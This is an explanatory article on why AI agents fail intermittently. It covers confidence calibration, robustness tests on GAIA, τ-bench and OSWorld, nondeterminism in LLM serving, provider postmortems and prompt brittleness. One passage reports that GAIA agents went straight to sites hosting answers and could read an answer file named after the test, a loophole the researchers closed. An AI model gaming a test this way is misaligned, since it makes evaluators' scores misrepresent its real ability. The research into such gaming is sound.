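Stated confidence is useful if it helps people decide which results to check, but good calibration doesn't guarantee that it will. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, yet its reports don't help anyone find the failures. Finding them requires discrimination, meaning that the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by pairing each success with each failure and calculating the fraction of pairs in which the agent was more confident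 about the success. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5.

Calibration has clearly improved. Older models often reported high confidence in tasks they had failed, and newer ones, especially the Claude models, do so less. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 reported less confidence than its results justified. Discrimination has not generally improved. On GAIA, calibration rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. This may be because the newer model no longer makes the mistakes that were easiest to recognise.

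On τ-bench, discrimination (how well an agent's confidence separates its correct results from its incorrect ones) has generally improved, but not by enough to be of much use. For most models, keeping only the results the agent was most confident about improved accuracy no more than keeping results at random. The only exceptions were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which showed a modest advantage.

This weakness shows only partly in the overall reliability score, because the score's predictability component is the Brier score, which rises with accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 79.2% of GAIA's questions right and had a Brier score of 0.80. If it had reported 79% confidence on every question, without trying to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, it would have scored 0.84.

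All these results are based on what agents reported when asked. Other methods, such as training a separate program to predict failures, might do better. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-reports because most customers of commercial models cannot see the models' internal probabilities and have no labelled data for training a predictor.

### Failing tools, reworded instructions and broken rules

In the fault test, the researchers made one in five calls to a tool or server go wrong. The most common faults were timeouts, server errors and refusals for sending too many requests. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy.

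For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. For example, a question about the population of the French capital became a fragment ending in "latest census pls". On GAIA, 11 of the 15 agents lost more than a tenth of their accuracy, and Claude 3 Haiku lost a third. Newer models did somewhat better. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 12% of its accuracy and GPT-5.5 lost 9%.

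Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with real technical failures but have trouble with rewording. However, the comparison is uneven, because rewording affected every run while most technical failures never reached the agent. According to the researchers' published code, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times before passing the error to the agent, and the retries have a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only about a tenth of the faults remain after all three retries, so errors reach the agent on about 2% of calls. An agent that makes 20 calls would get no errors in about two thirds of its runs.

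Some of the losses may also come from GPT-4o's rewrites. GPT-4o was instructed to preserve all the information in the original, but the only filter the paper describes removes versions shorter than ten characters. If a new version dropped a detail and the agent failed, the failure would still count against the agent's robustness.

Rewording the task hurt performance less on τ-bench than on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues explain that a request to an airline leads to one of a few possible actions, however the customer phrases it. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start with a different web search, and later steps build on the results.

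Agents have become much better at following rules. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule on 64% of tasks, compared with roughly 2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. GPT-4o judged these cases from records of the runs, and human checks of its judgements are listed as future work.

### Objections to the study

Mistakes in a test can make agents look worse than they are. Cuadron and colleagues found problems with the grading or the task itself in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Examples on the tracker's page for the cleaned test include answer keys with the wrong passenger details, answers that broke the airline's policy, ambiguous requests, and flights on dates that had already passed.

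According to the tracker's Google page, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 52.8% on the original tasks to 71.8% on the cleaned set, and its predictability rose from 0.56 to 0.78. Errors in the answer key can lower predictability by making a rightly confident agent look overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times still scores 1 for consistency even if every answer is marked wrong.

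On GAIA, agents sometimes went straight to websites that host the answers. They could also reach a file containing the answers, and file names revealed which test they were taking. The researchers closed these loopholes for the final version. They also discovered that the software around the model lacked a component for opening spreadsheets, so agents had failed every question that came with one. The outcome-consistency formula would have given this systematic failure a high score.

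The evidence is also narrow. The two tests cover a small part of what people use agents for, and Rabanser and colleagues ran each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A different scaffold might produce a different pattern. With just 26 tasks, outcome consistency on τ-bench falls by about 0.025 if a single task goes from five successes to four. Running the models at temperature zero may have made agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

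Others might choose different metrics. Engineers usually define reliability as the chance that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues do not estimate that chance, because people have not yet agreed on what counts as a failure for an agent or which tasks and conditions to include. A higher score is also not always better, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful. The researchers say people can drop or reweight the metrics that do not suit their purpose.

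The most fundamental objection is that agents will become reliable anyway as they become more capable. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but reply that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks and that harder tests will keep appearing. As long as agents sometimes fail, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

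The tracker supports that reply. Four agents answer between 31% and 34% of GAIA's questions correctly, yet their outcome consistency ranges from 0.58 to 0.73. But the objection also has some merit. If reliability means doing what people intend, an agent that always fails is completely unreliable, and a gain in accuracy is also a gain in reliability. The Gemini Flash models show how large that gain can be.

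In their article, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reliability is not necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend they measured continued linearly, agents would reach perfect reliability in three years. They doubt that it will, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the previous one. As of late November 2026, the tracker included no model released after May, so it cannot yet show whether the trend will continue.

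### Agents that operate a computer

Rabanser and colleagues compared models, whereas Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues looked for the causes of inconsistency. Their agents use a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The 361 tasks came from OSWorld, a standard test that includes jobs such as adding a row to a spreadsheet or changing the background of a slide. A program checks the result, often by requiring an exact match.

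The researchers ran Agent S3, an agent built on GPT-5, ten times on each task. It succeeded every time on about 36% of the tasks (its pass^10), only some of the time on 42%, and never on 22%, so it succeeded at least once on about 78% (its pass@10). In a separate set of runs, its average success rate was about 58%. At that rate, its pass^10 would have been 0.4% if failures were purely random and equally likely on every task, and 58% if the same tasks failed every time. The actual figure is well between the two, so both random and systematic failures are common.

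For their other experiments, the researchers used three runs per task and compared pass^3.

### Removing randomness from the agent

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to make agents consistent by removing the randomness from their choice of words. They took three smaller models that anyone can download, set the temperature to zero, and used server software designed to do the arithmetic the same way each time. In a further experiment, they also had the model write a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, then gave it that plan in every run.

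| pass^3 | Qwen3-VL-8B | OpenCUA | UI-TARS-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal randomness | 22.2% | 12.5% | 15.2% |
| No randomness in word choice | 16.6% | 18.0% | 20.5% |
| No randomness and a fixed plan | 21.9% | 18.8% | 16.9% |

Removing randomness by setting the temperature to zero helped OpenCUA and UI-TARS but hurt Qwen. Both results are possible because an agent without randomness always takes the path that looks most likely at each step, so it repeats the same path in every run. If an agent normally succeeds at a task 60% of the time, three runs will all succeed about 22% of the time (0.6³). Without randomness, that chance rises to 100% if the repeated path works and falls to zero if it doesn't.

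The average success rates fit this account. Without randomness, Qwen's fell from 32.9% to 29.3%, while the other two models' rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. Apparently, Qwen's most likely path was a bad one more often than theirs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues add that randomness can help an agent adapt when something small goes wrong. If a click misses a button, the agent may try something else instead of clicking in the same place again. They did not test how often this happened.

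Even without randomness, the runs differed. If they had been identical, every task would have succeeded three times or not at all, and Qwen's pass^3 would have equalled its average success rate of 29.3%, but it was 16.6%. The remaining variation presumably came from the computer and the web, where a page may load late or look different.

Fixed plans recovered most of Qwen's loss but did not raise its performance above where it started. OpenCUA gained slightly. The result for UI-TARS is unclear, because the paper reports a net gain of 14 reliably solved tasks over normal randomness, while its pass^3 figures imply a gain of only about six. A plan written before the work starts cannot cover everything that will appear on the screen, and following a bad plan every time has the same drawback as temperature zero.

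### Changing the desktop, the instructions and the feedback

The remaining experiments used larger models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. None of them removed randomness from the agent.

| pass^3 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
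| Retries, told only that the attempt failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

To test cosmetic changes, the researchers combined one normal run with two in which they changed the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and position of the dock (the bar that holds the icons). These changes should not affect how to do a task, although the time zone could conceivably matter if the task involves dates. Claude's pass^3 fell by 5.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by 3.8, but only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Kimi's hardly changed, perhaps because Kimi was already so inconsistent on an unchanged desktop.

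Clearer instructions raised pass^3 for all three models. When an instruction has two reasonable readings, an agent may choose differently each time and fail on some runs, which looks like bad luck, or it may always choose the reading that the checking program rejects and fail on every run. Removing randomness makes the agent choose the same reading every time, but that reading may be the wrong one. A clearer instruction specifies what the user wants.

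For example, one task was to add a note to a slide. Kimi added a comment, but the test required speaker notes. Another task was to make Times New Roman the default font. GPT-5 changed the default only for the open document, but the test required a change for all documents. More consistent word choice would not have resolved either misunderstanding.

GPT-5 gained 12.2 percentage points from clearer instructions, Claude gained 6.1 and Kimi gained 2.5. Removing randomness had given OpenCUA and UI-TARS more than 5 points each. Clearer instructions were more dependable because they made no model worse, but their gains were not always larger. The two experiments used different models, so a direct comparison is uncertain.

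A more serious problem is that some of the improvement came from telling agents how to satisfy the checker. To produce the clearer instructions, the researchers gave GPT-5 the code of the checking program and asked it to add whatever details the program checked for. They then corrected 25 of the 361 new instructions by hand, 20 because the task had become impossible and five because it had become too easy.

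Sometimes the checker was wrong. One instruction asked for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the checker accepted only three. Agents that listed five failed every time, then succeeded every time when a new instruction asked for three. The test had caused the original failures, and the agents had become no better at doing what a user wanted.

The same caution applies to the retries. In one version, the agent was told only that its attempt had failed, and could try again up to five times. In the other, a language model playing the user also explained what was wrong, using information from the checker. Every model did best in the second version. But in one task, Claude had to turn off a setting called "Dim screen when inactive". It turned off the setting of that name and failed because the checker tested a different one. The simulated user then told it which setting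 to change and what value to enter.

Retrying without an explanation does not have this problem, though it still requires a way to recognise failures. It raised Kimi's pass^3 by 13.9 percentage points, far more than clearer instructions did. GPT-5 and Claude gained slightly less from it than from clearer instructions. This suggests that chance caused a larger share of Kimi's failures than of the other two models', since a second attempt helps most when the first failed by chance.

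### Learning from earlier runs

Finally, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to help agents settle on a method that works. They kept the clearer instructions, compared successful and failed runs of each task, and turned the differences into advice and a plan for the next set of runs. They repeated this process once. Unlike the fixed plans in the earlier experiment, these plans drew on the agent's previous attempts at the task.

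GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 61.8% after the first round and 65.1% after the second. Kimi's rose from 38.2% to 43.5%, then fell to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2%, then recovered to 66.2%. The researchers suspect that Claude did worse because it often works by writing code, whose effects may not appear on the screen. Their system for comparing runs relied on visible changes, so it may have missed important effects.

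The method also used the checking program to label each earlier run as a success or a failure. Developers often have no such program outside a test, and the discrimination scores on τ-bench suggest that they could not rely on asking the agent whether a run had succeeded.

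## Variation caused by computation and serving software

Even at temperature zero, most services can give different answers to the same prompt, because the way computers round when adding numbers can slightly change the tokens' scores from one request to the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore needed special server software for their runs without randomness.

### Why the order of addition matters

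Computers usually store fractions in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, whose exact total is 101.2. Working from left to right, it first gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. The same thing happens at the next two additions, so the total is 100. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair again gives 100, but the second gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

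Many language models run in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, although the software often adds at higher precision and rounds afterwards. Even at high precision, the total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

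### How other people's requests change the order

Graphics chips (GPUs) can add numbers in the order they arrive, but generating text with a language model doesn't normally involve any sums of that kind. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. This is evidence against the common explanation that answers vary because a GPU splits each sum among many small processors, which finish in an unpredictable order.

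The batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together, does vary. The software splits up each calculation in whatever way is fastest for that batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers on a chip with two processors. If there is only one request, each processor adds two of the numbers, so that neither is idle, and the chip then combines the results. If there are four requests, there is enough work for both processors without splitting up the sums, so each processor adds up whole requests from left to right. With the numbers above, the sum for a request would be 101 if it were processed alone and 100 in a batch of four.

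Users can't see how busy a server is, so the variation looks random to them, but the server would give the same answers if it received the same requests in the same groups.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al.) found that the number and version of GPUs, like batch size, are hidden conditions that can change a model's answers. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, other people's requests can even affect which sub-networks a token uses (*DiFR*, 2025).

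### From rounding to a different answer

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the same token still scores highest. But when two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may change as a result.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured how soon a model's answers diverge when the server groups requests differently. The same 350 requests were sent to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, first one at a time and then at six a second, so that the server processed them in changing groups. Each answer was 512 tokens long. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched throughout. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately. However, comparing answers token by token can exaggerate the change, because one extra word shifts every token after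 it.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

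The lab then replaced the relevant calculations with batch-invariant versions, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. This is good evidence that batching caused the variation in this case. The variation was not necessarily a failure, because Queens is part of New York City and both versions of the birthplace were right.

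Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, checked whether the answers stayed correct. They gave 1,319 school-level maths problems to a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, again at temperature zero. The server handled eight problems at a time, then 64, then all at once. The wording of the solution changed with the load on 790 problems (60%), and the final answer changed on 33 (2.5%). For Llama-3.1-70B, the wording changed on 484 problems and the answer on 16.

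Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% at every load, so the answers that became right nearly balanced those that became wrong. At least 50 of the 83 mistakes it made at the lightest load were the same at every load, because only 33 answers changed at all. The effect of load may well be larger for agents, which generate much more text and act on it.

Rounding can also affect what a model learns. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates answers while another recalculates the probability of each token and adjusts the model to earn more reward. If the two programs round differently, the adjustments are based on slightly wrong probabilities. Xin and colleagues tried a training recipe already known to be unstable. With standard software, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 in about 200 steps. When they made the two programs match exactly, it reached 0.843. Thinking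 Machines Lab also prevented a collapse without an exact match, by using a statistical correction for the mismatch.

### The cost of identical answers

Batch-invariant software is slower because it can't use the fastest method for each batch. In a speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, a server with one GPU took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with its standard software. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42. The lab had made little effort to optimise either deterministic version.

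A customer who needs identical answers to repeated requests can slow down the server for other customers. Gond and colleagues measured a server producing 931 tokens a second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 had to be deterministic, the whole batch switched to slower calculations and throughput fell to about 415 tokens a second.

In 2026, researchers found several ways to make output repeatable with less computation. Gond and colleagues generate text with the fast software, then recalculate it in fixed-size blocks and discard any tokens that don't match. More than half of the requests needed no correction. *CoRun* processes each prompt separately, then pads every later batch with dummy tokens to keep its size constant. It produced 15% to 324% more text per second than batch-invariant software, but it wastes computation when few people are using the server.

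*Detent* keeps most of the fast calculations and fixes only the settings that would otherwise depend on the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. However, the settings have to suit the traffic, and one test took more than four times as long with settings chosen for a different kind. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, also describes batch-invariant calculations with little loss of speed. Lost speed is therefore becoming a weaker reason to accept varying answers.

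Serving software can produce varying token scores even in its deterministic mode. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested two versions of the mode in vLLM and two in SGLang, checking whether every token score stayed identical when they changed the batch, the way the server divided up the prompt, or its use of saved work. Three of the four versions passed every comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, but all four failed some with Gemma3-4B. Users would not necessarily have seen different words, since a tiny change in a score rarely changes which token ranks first. Qin and colleagues also built their own server software and proved mathematically that such changes cannot affect its scores, assuming that certain components, such as the compiler, work correctly.

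Deterministic output can still be wrong. A server can make the same calculation error every time, and an answer can be false even when the server calculates it correctly. In the maths test, Qwen gave the same 84 wrong answers at every load when run in SGLang's deterministic mode.

If the serving software is deterministic, a model at temperature zero returns the same output whenever it receives the same prompt. A prompt that fails once will therefore fail every time, so engineers can reproduce the failure but users cannot fix it by retrying. A small change in wording can still produce a different result.

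### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

Rounding is a normal part of how servers work, but bugs can also affect a model's answers. In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse, while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in the software and servers that run the model.

The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers misrouted more requests, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Once a conversation had reached the wrong server,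 later messages tended to go there too, so some people got many poor answers in a row while others got none.

The second bug came from a faulty setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week. Anthropic didn't publish the share of requests affected.

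The third bug had been hidden by a workaround for a different problem. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from consideration at temperature zero, because parts of the calculation used different precision and could rank different tokens as the most probable. They added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem. This exposed a bug in the approximate method that the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had affected some requests to two other models.

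This last bug behaved much like Gray's Heisenbugs. It came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether the engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's usual tests missed this partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the test scores were noisy. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, about four questions in a 500-question test would go to the wrong servers. Even if Claude failed all four, the score would fall by less than a percentage point, and chance alone could easily move it by more. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them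 continuously on the servers that customers use.

All the fixes changed the software around the model. Some intermittent failures therefore come from outside the model, and a better model would not have prevented them.

### Older hardware and faulty chips

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent. The Codex team's report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), found no single large cause. A bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose could make an answer switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Performance also fell each time Codex summarised a long conversation to make room for more text, and a growing share of sessions were long enough to need this. Some of the decline people noticed may therefore have come from changes in how they used Codex.

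The team also ran tests on each type of hardware and found that some older machines did slightly worse. An analysis of which users kept coming back gave this finding some support, and OpenAI removed the machines. Tibo doesn't explain why they did worse.

Faulty chips can also produce wrong results without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few faulty processor cores in every several thousand machines. One core encrypted data wrongly but reversed its own mistake when decrypting, so the data looked fine until another core tried to read it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues examined more than a million processors at Alibaba in 2023 and found such faults in about 361 per million.

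*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that silent data corruption caused six of the 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. At that rate, a group of 1,000 GPUs would have one such interruption roughly every five months. The true rate of silent data corruption is probably higher, because this counts only the errors that engineers caught.

None of these figures measures how often a faulty chip gives a user a bad answer. Many wrong numbers inside a model would not change the words it produces. An error that did change them could look just like an ordinary mistake by the model, and it might disappear on a retry on another machine.

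### Changes behind a stable product name

A product such as Claude Code consists of a model, written instructions, settings and the software that manages the conversation. The company can change any of these without changing the product's name. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced a new round of complaints to three such changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. A message in the product explained the change, and users could reverse it, but most kept the default. After users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April.

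The second change was meant to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but it did so again at every later turn. Claude therefore continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it became forgetful and repeated itself. The bug affected only sessions resumed after such a break and lasted for the rest of the session, so it looked intermittent although it had a definite trigger. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews as well as Anthropic's tests, and the engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

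On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to limit text between actions to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. The company later ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction on 20 April. Each of the three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Developers who used the models directly, without Claude Code or Anthropic's related products, were unaffected.

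Customers usually learn about such problems from the company, if at all. On 27 October 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) that it was investigating a possible problem with one of its models. The first notice gave no cause.

Anyone with a copy of the model can check a provider by running the same prompt and comparing the results. If both sides use the same deterministic software and hardware, the results should match exactly. But as *DiFR* explains, providers use different chips and software, so a checker has to distinguish harmless rounding differences from a real change. Customers of Claude and ChatGPT can't make this comparison because Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the models.

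## Experiments that change the input or the setting

A few years ago, chatbots could often add two 50-digit numbers but still get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* and point out that the same model may answer correctly if the user types "3913 + 92 =". Such a failure is systematic, but it looks intermittent to a user who doesn't notice the change in wording. Many differences are even harder to spot, such as a stray space or the camera that took a photograph. Researchers look for these hidden causes by changing one feature of the input while keeping the task the same.

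### Models with equal scores and different behaviour

A number called the random seed determines the random values a neural network starts training from and, usually, the random order of its training examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in their seeds. On ordinary test photos, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photos, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photos barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

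D'Amour and colleagues call training underspecified when it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which developers take from the same source as the training data and keep back for testing. The test can't distinguish between these models, so the developer gets one of them by chance.

A simple model of an epidemic illustrates the problem. At first, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days each person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is ten days, and also if β is 1.2 and D is one day, so both pairs of values fit the early data equally well. But at the peak of the epidemic, 30% of the population would have the disease in the first case and 1.5% in the second.

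A larger image classifier had the same problem. Thirty copies averaged 86.2% accuracy on ordinary photos, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The standard deviation rose to 1.9 points when the researchers changed the photos' contrast.

Two separately trained copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16% of ordinary photos, although their accuracy was nearly identical. Retraining a model on the same data can therefore leave its test score almost unchanged but change which inputs it gets wrong. A customer may then find that the new version fails on a request the old one always handled correctly.

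### Shortcuts and changes after testing

Other faults would appear in every copy, because they help the program get the right answers in training. D'Amour and colleagues describe a study by Winkler and colleagues in which a program that diagnosed skin lesions from photographs relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not necessarily in use.

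Suppose 90% of the cancerous lesions in the data had ink around them, and only 10% of the harmless ones did. A program that checked only for ink would be right 90% of the time, both in training and on held-out photos from the same clinics. If a new clinic used the program before a doctor had examined the patient, no lesion would have ink, and the program would classify them all as harmless. This difference between the inputs in testing and those in use is called distribution shift.

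A real classifier would combine the ink with other features, so its failures would be less uniform. In a clinic where some staff draw on the skin before taking the photo and others afterwards, the same lesion might get two different diagnoses. More photos from the original clinics wouldn't correct the fault, because the ink does help predict the diagnosis there. The doctors who drew it may have known things that the photo doesn't show.

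The inputs can also change after testing, while the program stays the same. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a program that detects diabetic eye disease, varying only the random starting point for the last stage of training, and tested them on photos from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' performance varied more on these photos than on the standard test, and chance would not easily explain the difference. The stated probabilities of two copies matched the actual rate of disease about equally well for the four familiar cameras, but not for the new one. Only 287 photos came from the new camera, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

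If a clinic bought a different camera a year after testing an image-analysis program, the program's failure rate could change even if nobody changed the software. Similar drift can affect language models, for instance when a software library renames a function after a model's training has ended.

### Typos, stray characters and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six standard multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. They introduced typos and other small changes to words, put stray characters such as quotation marks around the question, added text such as emotional phrases, or had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. In checks of a sample, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the crucial information. For each kind of change, the table gives the loss of accuracy from the most harmful version, in percentage points:

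| Model | Changes to words | Stray characters | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Stray characters severely hurt the smallest Llama model's performance but had little effect on the two commercial models, both of which have since been superseded. Typos and similar changes hurt all four models about equally. Paraphrasing was mostly harmless, perhaps because GPT-4o cleaned up the questions as it rewrote them. Typical losses are smaller than these worst cases. The three most damaging changes to words lowered Claude's score by an average of 2.8 points when it answered without step-by-step reasoning and 2.4 points when it used it.

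Older models could be far more sensitive. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, although that figure comes from a different test. Romanou and colleagues also cite experiments in which reordering the options of multiple-choice questions changed models' scores.

Romanou and colleagues measure how much failures depend on wording by comparing differently worded versions of the same question. If a model gets a share p of the versions right, the variance of its results on that question is p(1 − p). This is zero if the model gets every version right or every version wrong, and largest if it gets half of them right. They average this over all the questions and divide by the total variance to get the share due to wording. That share was more than a quarter for the commercial models and about half for most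 of the open ones.

A model with 90% accuracy has a total variance of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If wording accounts for a quarter of that, two randomly chosen versions of the same question will get different results about 4.5% of the time. The true effect of wording may be smaller, because the researchers ran each version only once and could not separate wording from ordinary randomness.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

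Some of the largest effects of wording came from crude scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 wordings of the instructions for ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. They first used a common scoring method that compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options and ignores what it would write. Gemma-2, a small model from Google, scored from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they let Gemma-2 write out its answers and had a second language model judge whether each one matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

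Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording may be more a product of the scoring than a flaw in the models. This is convincing for average scores, but an average can stay the same while individual answers change. When people checked the answers to 50 of the ARC questions, the wording affected whether Gemma was right on 14% of them, though the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

Across all six tests in this check, 73% of questions had the same result under all 12 wordings. The figure was 88% for short factual questions and 52% for graduate-level science questions. Results for the other 27% varied with the wording, which matters little when comparing two models but does matter to someone who asks a question only once. The check covered only two models, Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1-mini, which are small and now old, so current models may well do better.

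### Requests spread over several messages

People often reveal what they want a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems, into short pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so his pile grows by 12 an hour and he needs five hours. In the split version, the first piece is only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The rate, the target and the melting come in separate pieces. A model that answers before it gets the piece about melting will get three hours, and it may rely on that answer later.

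Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original, a list of all its pieces in one message, and the same pieces spread over separate messages. In the third form, another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Models scored 95% as well on the list as on the original, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. When the pieces came in separate messages, scores fell by an average of 39%, even though models often had several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as they gave a right answer.

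Laban and colleagues also measured the gap between each model's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores on the same instruction. On average, this gap more than doubled, to about 50 points, while the 90th-percentile score fell by 16%. They conclude that the models mainly became less reliable, and only slightly less able.

That contrast depends partly on the choice of measures. If a task is scored as right or wrong, the 90th-percentile score stays at 100 as long as at least two of the ten runs succeed. A model whose chance of success fell from 90% to 60% on every instruction would therefore appear to lose almost no ability. Still, many of the failures were intermittent, since the same model succeeded on the same instruction in other runs.

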